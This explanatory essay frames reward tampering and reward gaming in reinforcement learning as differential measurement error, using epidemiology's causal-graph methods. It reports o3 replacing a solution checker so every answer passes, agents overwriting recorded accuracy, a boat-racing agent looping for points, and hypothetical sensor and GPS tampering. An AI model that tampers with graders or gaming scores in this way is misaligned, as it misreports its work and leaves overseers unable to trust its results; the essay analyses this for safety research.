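# Reward tampering as a measurement bias problem in causal graphs

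## What is measurement bias, and how does a causal graph show it?

Measurement bias, which epidemiologists also call information bias, is a systematic error in an estimated effect caused by a difference between a variable's recorded and true values. A larger study with the same faulty records gives a more precise estimate but does not remove the error. A related problem arises when developers train an AI agent, a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, on a numerical score called the reward. The reward is only a measurement of what the developers want, and an agent that raises it by changing the scoring process instead of doing the task engages in reward tampering. Epidemiologists developed their account of measurement bias without such agents in mind, so the parallel rests on comparing definitions.

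In a Canadian trial of treatments for multiple sclerosis, patients received one of two active regimens or a placebo. At each assessment, two neurologists examined every patient, one who knew the treatment and one who was blinded to it. *The impact of blinding on the results* (Noseworthy, Ebers and colleagues, 2001) compared the two sets of scores. The neurologists who knew the treatment recorded an apparent benefit at 6, 12 and 24 months for patients on weekly plasma exchange with cyclophosphamide and prednisone, while the blinded neurologists found none. Even the neurologists who knew the treatment saw no such benefit from the other active regimen, which used the two drugs without plasma exchange, so knowing the treatment did not inflate every score.

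The AI case comes from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR, an organisation that tests AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to solve programming-contest problems. The model wrote a trivial program and replaced the function that checks solutions with one that always reports success, so the measured accuracy was 1.0 whatever the program did. o3 received no reward for these scores, because this was a test and not training. METR takes the behaviour as evidence that the model had learned to cheat during training, when scores were rewarded.

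How often agents try this depends heavily on what they can access. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%) contained an attempt to exploit the scoring. Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the benchmark checks the work with its own clean copy of the code. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examines agents that rewrite their own supporting software, including the parts that evaluate and record their results. In one illustration, a two-line edit overwrites the measured accuracy with 1.0 before the program saves it. Across published runs of five such systems, the share of iterations with at least one suspect edit ranged from 18.3% to 84.6%, though the paper's definition of tampering also includes faults such as results credited to the wrong source.

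### Reading a causal graph

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow for each possible direct effect, pointing from cause to effect. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting node, because a cause must come before its effect. If two variables influence each other over time, the graph needs a separate node for each variable at each time. For example, obesity this year affects exercise next year, which affects obesity the year after. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than including one, because it rules out a direct effect instead of allowing for one. The graph must also include any common cause of two variables already in it. Experts choose the nodes and arrows based on their knowledge of how the data arose, and two experts may reasonably draw different graphs.

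A path is any unbroken run of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Some paths carry association and some do not. IARC's *Causal diagrams to evaluate sources of bias*, a chapter that the International Agency for Research on Cancer published for reviewers of cancer studies, explains the difference with red meat and colorectal cancer:

- **Chain:** red meat → body mass index → cancer. Influence passes along the arrows, so the two ends go together.
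- **Fork:** red meat ← family history → cancer. People with a family history of the disease may eat less meat and also run a higher risk. Diet and cancer then go together even if neither affects the other.
- **Collider:** red meat → hospitalisation ← cancer. Two arrows meet in the middle, and the path carries no association.

Conditioning on a variable means adjusting for it statistically or looking only at cases that share one value of it. Conditioning on the middle variable blocks a chain or a fork but opens a collider, so a study confined to hospital patients could find a link between meat and cancer that doesn't exist in the general population. A path is blocked if any point along it is blocked.

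These rules help to separate three kinds of bias. Confounding comes from an open path through a common cause of exposure and outcome, as with family history above. *A structural approach to selection bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) defines selection bias as a difference between the association among the people a study analyses and the association among everyone eligible, often because entry into the analysis is a collider. Measurement bias comes from the gap between a variable and its record. It requires neither confounding nor selection bias, so it can affect even a properly randomised trial from which nobody drops out.

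### Four types of measurement error

The standard way to draw that gap comes from Hernán and Cole (2009), in *Causal Diagrams and Measurement Bias*. Their example is a study of whether statins, a class of cholesterol drugs, damage the liver. Let A be the exposure (statin use), Y the true outcome (liver toxicity) and Y* the outcome in the study's records. Two arrows point into Y*. One comes from Y, because a usable record has to follow the truth to some degree. The other comes from U_Y, a node that stands for everything else that affects the record, such as a careless clerk or an insensitive test:

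A → Y → Y* ← U_Y

The exposure A likewise has a recorded version A* and an error node U_A. Hernán and Cole classify errors by two properties. Errors are independent if U_A and U_Y have no common cause, and dependent otherwise. They are nondifferential if the error in each variable is unrelated to the true value of the other, and differential otherwise. For the outcome, nondifferential error means f(U_Y | A) = f(U_Y), where f denotes a probability distribution.

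| Type of error | What the graph adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, nondifferential | Nothing | Haphazard data-entry mistakes in electronic records of statin use and liver toxicity |
| Dependent, nondifferential | A common cause of U_A and U_Y | A phone interview covers both drug use and illness, and the patient's memory affects both answers |
| Independent, differential | Y → U_A, or A → U_Y | The outcome is dementia, which impairs recall of past statin use; or physicians who suspect statins monitor users more closely |
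| Dependent, differential | A common cause and one of those arrows | Poor memory combined with either of the problems in the row above |

If the exposure has no effect, independent, nondifferential error does not create an association between the recorded variables (again leaving confounding and selection aside), but dependent or differential error can. If the exposure does have an effect, any of the four types of error can push the estimate towards zero or away from it. Hernán and Cole note that even independent, nondifferential error can reverse a trend if the recorded exposure does not rise steadily with the true one. It is therefore unsafe to dismiss nondifferential error, as people often do, on the assumption that it only dilutes a finding.

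According to IARC, even small amounts of dependent error can produce a strong apparent effect where the true effect is zero. Suppose a study misclassifies 10% of people on diet and 10% on disease. If the errors are independent, about 1% of people will be misclassified on both. A shared source of error, such as self-report for both, raises that figure.

### When the exposure is known exactly

In many settings, we know exactly which exposure occurred. A trial's pharmacy records which drug it dispensed, and a computer log holds the exact action an agent took. Then A* equals A, and U_A drops out of the graph, along with every problem that involves it. The main remaining question is whether an arrow runs from A to U_Y. If it does, the path A → U_Y → Y* carries association from the exposure to the recorded outcome without passing through the true outcome.

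Shahar's *Causal diagrams for encoding and evaluation of information bias* describes this situation for hormone replacement and cancer of the uterine lining. Gynaecologists probably examine patients more often after prescribing hormones, and more examinations mean more diagnoses. Hormone users would then have more recorded cancer even if hormones caused none. The same distortion can arise without an arrow from A if something like the physician's age affects both prescribing and examining. Randomisation removes this second route, because chance alone decides who gets the drug, but it doesn't remove the first. An analyst who has counted the examinations can block the path by adjusting for their number. But if the disease itself also prompts examinations, their frequency is a collider, and adjusting for it introduces bias.

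The multiple sclerosis trial fits the same graph. Treatment is A, the course of the disease is Y, the neurologist's score is Y*, and the neurologist's knowledge of the treatment lies on the path from A to U_Y. Blinding the neurologist removes that path. In the o3 case, the action itself rewrote the checker, so the path from action to record is even shorter.

An arrow from A to U_Y can represent different mechanisms. In *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference*, Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues (2026) distinguish an additive form, in which the exposure shifts the recorded outcome up or down, from a multiplicative form, in which it changes how closely the recorded outcome matches the true one. They say a causal graph cannot depict the multiplicative form. The o3 case looks like an extreme example of this form, because after the edit the score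 no longer depended on the quality of the program.

### Error rates, and what a graph leaves out

Two rates describe the quality of a yes-or-no measurement. The false-positive rate is the share of negative outcomes that the measurement records as positive, and the false-negative rate is the share of positive outcomes that it records as negative. When a program scores an agent's work, "positive" means a good result, so a false positive is a bad outcome scored as good. The language model that Wang and colleagues used as an auditor missed about 25% of the tampering edits that the researchers had planted, and its false-positive rate was 6.3%.

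Error rates that differ between groups can create a false difference in the results. For parents' reports of asthma in their children, Wijesuriya and colleagues used a false-negative rate of 17% and a false-positive rate of 10% in a simulation. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 children have asthma, parents report it for 83 of those 100 and for 90 of the 900 healthy children, a total of 173, or 17.3%. If breastfeeding has no effect, asthma is equally common among children who were and were not breastfed. With the same error rates, both groups show 17.3%, so the comparison is correct even though each figure is well above the true 10%. But if parents who breastfed made false reports for only 5% of healthy children, their group would show 12.8%, and breastfeeding would seem to reduce asthma by 4.5 percentage points solely because of the difference in reporting.

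If the second false-positive rate were 9.9% instead of 5%, the spurious gap would be under a tenth of a percentage point, but the graph for this example would be identical. Hernán and Cole caution that causal diagrams show the structure of a bias and not its magnitude. They generally do not show its direction either, although some versions with signs on the arrows sometimes can. An arrow from A to U_Y is therefore a reason to estimate error rates, but it does not establish that a result is badly wrong.

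### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the agent takes an action in some state (the current situation of its environment), receives a reward, and moves to a new state. The policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training changes the policy to increase the expected total reward. In the basic loop that *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes, the algorithm runs the current policy, collects the states, actions and rewards, uses the total rewards to adjust the policy, and starts again. Many algorithms subtract a baseline, a typical total for the state, so that each adjustment reflects whether an action did better or worse than usual. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the resulting quantity, the advantage of action a in state s, as Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q is the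 expected total reward after taking that action and then following the policy, and V is the expected total from following the policy throughout. In effect, training repeatedly compares actions by their recorded scores, much as a trial compares treatments by their recorded outcomes. In a trial, a faulty record misleads the people who read the results, but in training it makes the agent more likely to repeat whichever action the fault favoured.

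## How can a reward signal be drawn as a mismeasured outcome?

The graph for a mismeasured outcome has four nodes, and reinforcement learning has a counterpart for each. The agent's action A replaces the exposure. The true outcome becomes the true reward R*, the score an outcome would get if the designers could measure it as they intend. The recorded outcome becomes the observed reward R, the score the learning algorithm receives. (This reverses the notation in epidemiology, where the star marks the recorded outcome, Y*.) The error node U_R stands for everything else that affects R, above all the state of the reward channel, meaning the sensors, code, raters and learned models that turn an outcome into a score.

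A → R* → R ← U_R

If the action can change the channel, the graph has an arrow from A to U_R. The error is then differential, because two actions with equally good results can receive different scores.

| Node | Multiple sclerosis trial | METR's test of o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Treatment | Writing a trivial program and replacing the checker |
| True outcome (Y or R*) | Course of the disease | Whether the program solves the problems |
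| Recorded outcome (Y* or R) | Neurologist's score | Measured accuracy |
| Error node (U_Y or U_R) | Neurologist's knowledge of the treatment, among other things | The function that checks solutions |

The exposure A can also be the choice of agent, as when someone compares two finished agents on a benchmark. The channel then includes the test cases, the program that generates inputs and the program that decides whether a run passed. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) treats these parts as a system to audit in its own right. If a score changes because one of them changed, while the property being measured stayed the same, the paper counts that as a failure of validity and not as a difference in capability.

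### Work that already connects the two sides

The nearest precedent for this translation concerns medical and other institutional decisions, not rewards for an agent. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) draws a causal diagram in which a decision affects both the outcome of interest and the imperfect record of it, with separate false-positive and false-negative rates for each decision. In its example, an algorithm helps select patients for a high-risk care programme, using the cost of care as a stand-in for medical need. The false-positive rate was 0.37 and the false-negative rate 0.39 among patients outside the programme, compared with 0.64 and 0.13 among those enrolled. Closer supervision of enrolled patients could explain the difference, since it raises costs whatever the patient's need.

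These figures also show why one summary of accuracy is not enough. Youden's J, one minus the sum of the two error rates, measures how well a yes-or-no record separates positive cases from negative ones. It is 0.24 outside the programme and 0.23 inside, so cost is about equally informative in both groups. But if the same share of each group had high medical need, the records would still show high need about 27 percentage points more often among the enrolled.

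In this model, the decision-maker isn't trained to raise the recorded cost, as it would be in reinforcement learning. Work on rewards has borrowed some of the same tools. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) and *Checking the Checkers* (2026) both use Youden's J to describe verifiers, the programs or models that automatically score an agent's output. *Checking the Checkers* assumes that mistakes depend only on the true reward. This assumption, which an epidemiologist would call nondifferential error, rules out tampering. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a less restrictive model, in which the true utility of a response is the predicted reward plus an error term, u(x, y) = r̂(x, y) + ε(x, y), where x is the prompt and y the response. Since the response is the agent's action, the error can differ between actions.

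Other work is less directly related. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), which also draws causal diagrams of imperfect labels in decision-making, points to latent class analysis and the Hui–Walter method, which estimate a test's error rates without a perfect reference test. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) uses the economics of employment contracts, in which agents shift effort from hard-to-measure tasks to easy-to-measure ones. Mateusz's post *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* draws a chain from intervention to target to measure, and describes failures in which an action has effects through side channels that the diagram omitted. An overlooked arrow from A to U_R would be one such side channel, although the post mostly sets the measure aside. The claim that reward tampering is a case of differential outcome error remains an inference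 from the two sets of definitions.

### Corrupt reward decision processes

The usual formal model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, in which the current state and action fix the probability of each next state, and a single function assigns a reward to each state. With only one reward function, the model has no room for measurement error. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, add a corruption function C, which takes the current state and its true reward and returns the reward that the agent observes:

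R(s) = C_s(R*(s))

The subscript matters because the corruption can differ between states. In one of their hypothetical examples, a household robot finds that its reward sensor fails in the shower and gives the maximum reading whenever the robot stands there. If rewards run from 0 to 1, C turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves it unchanged in states where the sensor works. For a yes-or-no reward, the sensor in the shower has a false-positive rate of 1 and a false-negative rate of 0, so Youden's J is zero and the reading gives no information about the robot's work. Guerdan and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that the two error rates for each decision add up to less than one.

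In the other example, which is real, Amodei and Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing game in 2016. The agent learned to score highly by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, but it lost every race. The observed and true rewards roughly agree on most routes, but on this loop the observed reward is high and the true reward is zero.

The action affects C only through the state, which it helps determine, but this is the dependence that matters for measurement bias. Suppose the robot can stand in the shower or in the hallway, and the house stays equally dirty either way. The true reward is 0 in both cases, but the observed reward is 1 in the shower and 0 in the hallway. The error is differential because it depends on the action even when the true outcome is the same.

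Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues contrast corruption with ordinary noise, which most reinforcement learning methods allow for. A corrupt reward is harder to deal with because it can differ from the true reward even on average. This contrast is different from the one between differential and nondifferential error. If C turned every reward r into 1 − r in every state, the error would depend only on the true reward and so would be nondifferential, yet an agent trained on it would seek out the worst outcomes. All of their examples violate the assumption that the observed reward stays close to the true one, and they prove that with no restriction on C every agent can do badly.

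In this model, the same function C represents a broken sensor, a badly chosen scoring rule and an agent that has taken control of its own reward. A graph can distinguish these cases only if it shows the parts of the channel separately.

### Two routes to a higher score

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and the quantities it maximises. By convention, decisions are squares, these quantities are diamonds and all other variables are circles. Solid arrows show causal influence. Dotted arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides, and its policy can use only that information.

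Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use these diagrams to look for instrumental goals, which are things an agent has reason to bring about because they lead to more reward. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it is able to cause the event and the event in turn raises its observed reward. On a diagram, influencing a variable can be an instrumental goal only if the variable lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward. Three such paths matter here:

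- action → state → observed reward
- action → implemented reward function → observed reward
- action → observation function → observation → observed reward

The first route is the one the designers want: the agent earns reward by changing the world. The second is reward-function tampering. The implemented reward function is usually a computer program, and an agent may be able to change its code or output. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, so a capable agent could in principle use the game's controls to set its score. o3 also tampered with the reward function when it replaced the checking function. When developers train the reward function on human feedback, an agent could also corrupt that feedback, which Everitt, Hutter and colleagues also count as reward-function tampering.

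The third path is input tampering, in which the agent leaves the reward function intact but changes the information that function receives about the world. In one hypothetical case, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and it stops driving. An agent could also hold a picture in front of the camera.

Both tampering paths extend across time steps. The current reward function is already set when the agent acts, so the action can affect only later versions. The diagram therefore has a separate node for the reward function at each step.

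The last path resembles Hernán and Cole's graph. The state and the observation function both cause the observation, just as Y and U_Y both cause Y*, and tampering adds an arrow from A to the observation function. The implemented reward function and the observation function are thus two components of U_R. The influence diagram also includes an agent that may gain from the error, whereas nobody in the multiple sclerosis trial chose plasma exchange to raise a neurologist's score.

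Hernán and Cole draw an arrow from the true outcome to its record. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues instead compute both rewards from the same state, using the implemented function for R and the intended function for R*. The two rewards agree because they have a common cause (R* ← state → R), not because one causes the other. This graph is often more natural for an automatic score, since a program that checks unit tests never receives the quality of the code as an input. It also allows some features of the state to raise R without affecting R*.

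### What a missing path can prove

If no directed path leads from an agent's action through the reward function to its reward, the agent cannot gain by changing that function. The presence of such a path doesn't prove that the agent can gain, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues give the example of a reward function that already assigns the maximum reward to every state. The diagram still contains the path, but tampering could not raise the reward. They conclude that a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot show that one exists.

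Hernán and Cole warn that causal diagrams show the structure of a bias but not its magnitude, because an arrow shows only that one variable can affect another, not how strongly. Even where tampering would increase the reward, a particular agent may lack the skill to do it or may never discover it in training.

A proof that an incentive is absent is reliable only if the diagram is accurate. Someone who had not heard of the Super Mario bug would draw no arrow from the player's moves to the scoring code, and the diagram would rule out an incentive that exists. Whoever draws the diagram needs to know the software and its access permissions, just as an epidemiologist needs to know how a clinic keeps its records.

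In some designs, nobody can remove the path from the agent's behaviour through a human rater to the reward. *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, considers a person who rates an agent's behaviour. The person has to observe the behaviour, so it can always influence them, and their state affects the rating. A second AI system that advises the rater may make manipulation harder, but it doesn't remove the path.

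Differential error is also distinct from an incentive to tamper. If a robot's cleaning arm sometimes knocks its camera out of line and lowers the score, the error depends on the action and biases comparisons between actions against using that arm. The agent has no reason to misalign the camera, but it may learn to avoid a good way of cleaning.

### Gaming leaves the channel unchanged

In the boat race, the scoring code worked as written throughout. The agent exploited an existing flaw in the code, which is reward gaming rather than tampering. The error is still differential, because an agent that drifted aimlessly would also have a true reward of zero but would score far less than one circling in the lagoon.

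The error node U_R covers everything besides R* that affects the recorded reward, so it has two components. Tampering changes the first, which is the state of the reward channel. Gaming changes the second, which consists of features of the outcome that affect the score but not R*, such as the number of targets hit in the boat race. If U_R included only the channel, gaming would involve no arrow from A to U_R, and the graph would make the error look harmless.

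*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a case of this kind. People's preference for a response depends only on the quality of its content, but the reward model learns to predict that preference from the response's length and a noisy measure of its quality. A hidden variable affects both quality and length, so length helps to predict preference, and the reward model gives it a positive weight. An agent can then pad a response without improving it or changing the reward model, and its reward rises by that weight times the added length.

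Recent cases with language models include both gaming and tampering. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation, lists exploiting visible tests and manipulating the execution environment as distinct mechanisms of reward hacking, a term that covers both behaviours. Among the cases it takes from METR, writing code to fit the visible tests would be gaming, while manipulating the timer that measures a program's speed would be tampering. Using a clean copy of the grader, as OWE-Bench does, defeats an agent that edits the grader but not one that has found a wrong answer the original grader accepts.

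The border between the two is less firm than these cases suggest. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues define reward-function tampering as influencing the implemented reward function by violating a condition under which the designers expect it to match the intended one. One such condition is that the agent leaves the source code and the training feedback alone. An agent tampers with inputs if it pushes the relation between the world and the observation outside its intended range. Turning a camera changes what it records but is normally allowed, whereas covering the lens with a photograph is not. The camera records whatever is in front of it in both cases, so the distinction depends on the designers' intentions rather than the camera's physics.

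*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) shows how the same event can count as either specification gaming or input tampering. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond and fools the sensors after the diamond is gone. If the reward is officially for the appearance of a diamond in the vault, the system has gamed a poor specification. If the reward is officially for the diamond itself, the system has tampered with the inputs. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues accept some overlap and describe input tampering as a kind of gaming. The error can be classified as differential in either case, because that depends only on whether actions with the same true reward get systematically different scores.

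### Is there a true reward?

Every graph so far has contained R*, but it is reasonable to doubt that R* exists. Even in the boat race, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues allow that the true reward could be the final position or the time taken, depending on what the designers intended. *Checking the Checkers* makes a similar point about verifiers for reasoning problems. Accepting a correct answer that rests on flawed steps is a false positive if R* requires valid reasoning as well as a correct answer, but not if R* concerns only the final answer. The error rates of the same verifier on the same answers therefore depend on how R* is defined.

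Epidemiologists have had this argument about body mass index (BMI), weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. Hernán and Cole distinguish a construct, which researchers care about but cannot observe, from the measure they use for it. BMI is a measure of adiposity, a construct with no precise definition that covers several physiological characteristics related to body weight. Hernán and Cole mention that dividing weight by height to the power of 2.5 might capture it better. A BMI computed from someone's records is only a recorded number, so it cannot cause disease.

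They still see a case for using BMI, because in their diagram recorded BMI and recorded disease are associated only if adiposity affects disease. The association is therefore indirect evidence about the construct, provided that the measurement errors are independent and nondifferential. By the same reasoning, developers could accept a loosely defined R* as long as the observed reward responded only to the outcome they care about, but tampering and gaming both violate that condition.

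Hernán and Taubman argued that the effect of having a BMI of 20 is too vague to study, because exercise and liposuction can both produce that BMI but could affect mortality differently. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that this standard would stop epidemiologists from treating obesity, high blood pressure or high cholesterol as causes, even though the field has done so successfully.

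That dispute concerns a vague exposure, whereas in the reward problem the agent's action is exact and the outcome is vague. *Composite variable bias* is closer to the reward problem because it extends the criticism of BMI to outcomes. It argues that variables computed from other variables have no reliable role in causal inquiry, and recommends studying the components. Many rewards are composites too. A coding reward that adds points for correctness, speed and style can rise while correctness falls. Recording the three separately would reveal the fall, but it would not settle how much each should count.

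An analyst can compare two actions without an exact value for R* if the reasonable definitions of R* agree on which result is better. Any sensible definition ranks a program that solves nothing below one that solves the problems, so o3's perfect score was wrong under all of them. Ward and colleagues mention a less clear case, a summary that sounds credible but misses key points. Two careful readers may disagree about which points are key. Where reasonable definitions disagree about which result is better, the false-positive rate has no single value to estimate.

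A deeper problem arises when an agent changes what people want. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues assume a fixed intended task, so no arrow leads from the agent's actions to the intended reward function. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender system that could increase engagement by changing its users' preferences and mood. If those preferences define R*, the system's action changes the standard as well as the outcome, and a high rating could be accurate by the user's new preferences but wrong by the old ones. The BMI example has no equivalent problem, since calculating BMI does not change anyone's adiposity. The designers have to decide whether R* refers to what the user wanted before or after the system acted before anyone can call such a rating an error.

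## When does a mismeasured reward still rank actions correctly?

Once the designers have decided what the true reward means, they can ask how much error they can tolerate in the observed reward. Training compares actions with one another, so the observed reward can be inaccurate as long as it ranks them correctly. For a yes-or-no reward, a short calculation shows when it does.

### The same error rates for every action

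Let both rewards be 1 for success and 0 for failure. Write f for the false-positive rate and m for the false-negative rate. A failure receives an observed reward of 1 with probability f, so failures average f. Successes average 1 − m. A single straight line passes through both points:

E[R | R*] = f + (1 − m − f)R* = f + J·R*

Here E[R | R*] is the average observed reward among outcomes with true reward R*, and the slope is Youden's J.

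Now suppose the error is nondifferential, so that all actions share one f and one m. An action with true success rate p then has an observed success rate of f + Jp. Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, apply this formula separately to treated and untreated patients, and IARC's *Information bias* uses it for the share of people whom a study records as exposed. For two actions, the difference between the observed rates is

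(f + Jp₁) − (f + Jp₂) = J(p₁ − p₂)

The false-positive rate cancels, and the observed gap is J times the true gap. If J is positive, the ranking stays the same. If J is zero, all actions look equally good, and if J is negative, the ranking reverses.

If f = 0.1 and m = 0.2, then J = 0.7, and two actions with true success rates of 0.6 and 0.4 have observed rates of 0.52 and 0.38. The gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.14, but the better action still ranks first.

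A trial of sildenafil (Viagra) shows the same shrinkage in real data. Cappelleri and Chambers (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, counted a man as a success if he scored above 25 on a questionnaire. By that rule, 54 of 112 men on the drug (48.2%) and 16 of 115 on placebo (13.9%) succeeded. Earlier validation work had found a false-positive rate of 12% and a false-negative rate of 3% for the questionnaire, so J is 0.85. If those rates hold in both groups, the true success rates are about 42.6% and 2.3%, and the gap is 40 percentage points instead of 34. The ratio of the two rates changes far more, from 3.5 to 18.8, because most of the recorded successes on placebo were false positives. Reinforcement learning mostly uses differences, through the advantage, so the smaller distortion in the gap is the relevant one.

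An average score that happens to be right is weak evidence about J. In an example from Goldstein and colleagues, a test has f = 0.1 and m = 0.3, and 25% of the population has the disease. The measured prevalence is also 25%, because the number of cases the test misses equals the number of healthy people it flags.

### How J affects the speed of learning

Policy-gradient methods, the usual way to train language models by reinforcement learning, adjust the policy in the direction that raises the average observed reward fastest. With shared error rates, that average equals f plus J times the average true reward for every policy. So if J is positive, the direction of steepest improvement is the same for both rewards, and only the step size differs. In the limit of very small steps, an agent trained with J = 0.7 follows the same path as one trained on the true reward but takes 1/0.7, or about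 1.4, times as long.

*Rate or Fate?* analyzes GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to one prompt and divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the paper's equations, the probability of a wrong answer falls to zero if J is positive, stays constant if J is zero and rises to one if J is negative. When J is positive, noise therefore changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up.

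The delay can be much longer than J alone suggests. With a perfect verifier, the standard deviation shrinks as wrong answers become rare, and dividing by it enlarges the updates. False negatives keep the standard deviation high, so the updates lose this boost. For f = 0.1 and m = 0.2, the paper's formulas imply that training takes about three times as long as with a perfect verifier to reduce wrong answers to 1%, and nearly 30 times as long to reduce them to 0.01%.

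This result requires the model to already produce a correct answer occasionally, since otherwise training has nothing to reinforce. The equations also give every wrong answer the same chance of passing, so they don't cover answers that change the verifier.

### A tampering action with its own error rates

We can add a third action to the example. Its true success rate is 10%, but it tampers with the checker, so 90% of its failures pass and none of its successes fail. Its observed success rate is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91.

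| Action | True success rate | f | m | J | Observed success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful solution | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.52 |
| Hasty solution | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.38 |
| Tampering | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.91 |

The worst action now ranks first by a wide margin, even though J is positive for all three. A positive J means only that an action's successes score higher on average than its own failures. Ranking different actions correctly also requires f to cancel, and here it doesn't. Much less effective tampering would still beat the careful solution. With a true success rate of 0.1 and no false negatives, a false-positive rate above about 0.47 is enough.

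Someone who checks only overall accuracy could easily miss the problem. Suppose the agent tampers 1% of the time and chooses the other two actions equally often. A large random sample of its work would give a J of about 0.69, almost the same as without tampering. If training then led the agent to tamper every time, J would fall to 0.1.

Differential error can also reverse a ranking without any tampering. If the careful solution is unusual and the checker rejects half of its successes, its observed rate drops to 0.34, below that of the hasty solution. IARC describes differential error in cancer research, where women who work night shifts may attend breast screening less often, so doctors would miss more of their cancers. Goldstein and colleagues advise against guessing how differential error will bias an estimate. They also argue that it is the safer default assumption, because validation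 studies are usually too small to establish that error rates are equal.

### Nondifferential error and graded rewards

*Reflection on modern methods* (van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold, 2020) lists five myths about measurement error, including the rule of thumb that it makes an effect look smaller than it is. For nondifferential error in a yes-or-no outcome, with the exposure known exactly, the rule follows from the algebra above whenever J is positive, but it holds only on average. A particular study can still overstate an effect by chance, and overstatement is likely when researchers report only statistically significant results. An algorithm that tries many actions a few times each and favours the highest scorer selects in a similar way.

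Several exceptions to the rule involve errors in the exposure. For instance, IARC notes that with more than two exposure categories, nondifferential error can exaggerate the risk in a middle category. These exceptions matter less for rewards, where the action is known exactly, but this reasoning does not cover graded outcomes.

With a yes-or-no reward, E[R | R*] is always a straight line because there are only two points to join, but with a graded reward it can be a curve. Suppose R* runs from 0 to 1 and the observed reward is its square, R = R*². The error depends only on the true reward, so it is nondifferential, and better outcomes always get higher scores. An action that always achieves 0.55 has a higher true average than one that achieves 0 or 1 with equal probability (0.55 versus 0.5). But its observed average is lower (0.3025 versus 0.5), so an agent trained on the observed reward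 would learn to choose the gamble. A curve that bends the other way, such as a square root, would make the agent favour consistent outcomes too much.

Nonlinear measurements are common. In a nutrition study that IARC describes, men under-reported the protein they ate by about 19% at a true intake of 68.3 grams a day and by 39% at 158.3 grams. A group split evenly between those two intakes eats 113.3 grams on average, slightly more than a group in which everyone eats 112 grams. But on the fitted curve, the first group would report 76.0 grams on average and the second 76.8. The reversal is small because the curve bends only slightly and the groups' average intakes are close.

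When the error is nondifferential, either of two conditions rules out such reversals. The first is that E[R | R*] is a straight line with a positive slope. The second is that E[R | R*] is increasing and, for every level of true reward, the better action is at least as likely as the other to exceed it. The gamble and the sure 0.55 do not meet the second condition, because the gamble is more likely to exceed 0.9 but less likely to exceed 0.5.

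Turning the graded score into pass or fail does not necessarily help. Goldstein and colleagues warn that dividing a continuous measure into categories can make the error differential. Suppose a program works only if its true quality is at least 0.5, and the measured quality is always 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, with equal probability. An action whose failures all have a true quality of 0.45 then has a false-positive rate of 0.5, and an action whose failures all have a true quality of 0.1 has a rate of zero, even though the original error did not depend on the action. If the first action produces a working program 30% of the time and the second 50%, and the working programs from both score well above the pass mark, their observed pass rates are 65% and 50%, which reverses their true order.

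### Why no agent can learn without assumptions

The examples so far specify the error rates, but an agent sees only the observed rewards. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues prove that such an agent cannot work out the error rates if the corruption can take any form.

They measure failure by regret, which is the true reward an agent misses compared with the best policy for its environment. Worst-case regret is the agent's regret in whichever possible environment it does worst. Their "no free lunch" theorem concerns a class of environments that contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function. In that class, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest worst-case regret that any agent could have. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image:

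1. Take an environment with true reward R*(s) in state s and corruption function C. In the mirror environment, the true reward is 1 − R*(s), so good states become bad and bad states become good. The mirror's corruption function first undoes this swap and then applies C.
2. The observed reward is the same in both environments, because C ends up acting on R*(s) either way. The agent sees identical data and must behave identically.
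3. At every step, the true rewards in the two environments add up to 1. If the agent collects G in the first environment over t steps, it collects t − G in the mirror.
4. Let M be the most that any policy could collect in the first environment and L the least. The best possible total in the mirror is then t − L. The agent's regret is M − G in the first environment and (t − L) − (t − G) = G − L in the mirror.
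5. The two regrets add up to M − L, so at least one of them is half of M − L or more. Choosing the environment where M − L is largest gives the theorem.

Suppose a robot can spend each of 100 steps either in the shower or baking cakes. In one environment only baking has value, and in another only the shower does. A robot that bakes for 70 steps has a regret of 30 in the first and 70 in the second. A robot that splits its time equally has a regret of 50 in both, and no strategy can guarantee less. Without further information, the robot has no more reason to distrust its high readings in the shower than the readings it gets from baking.

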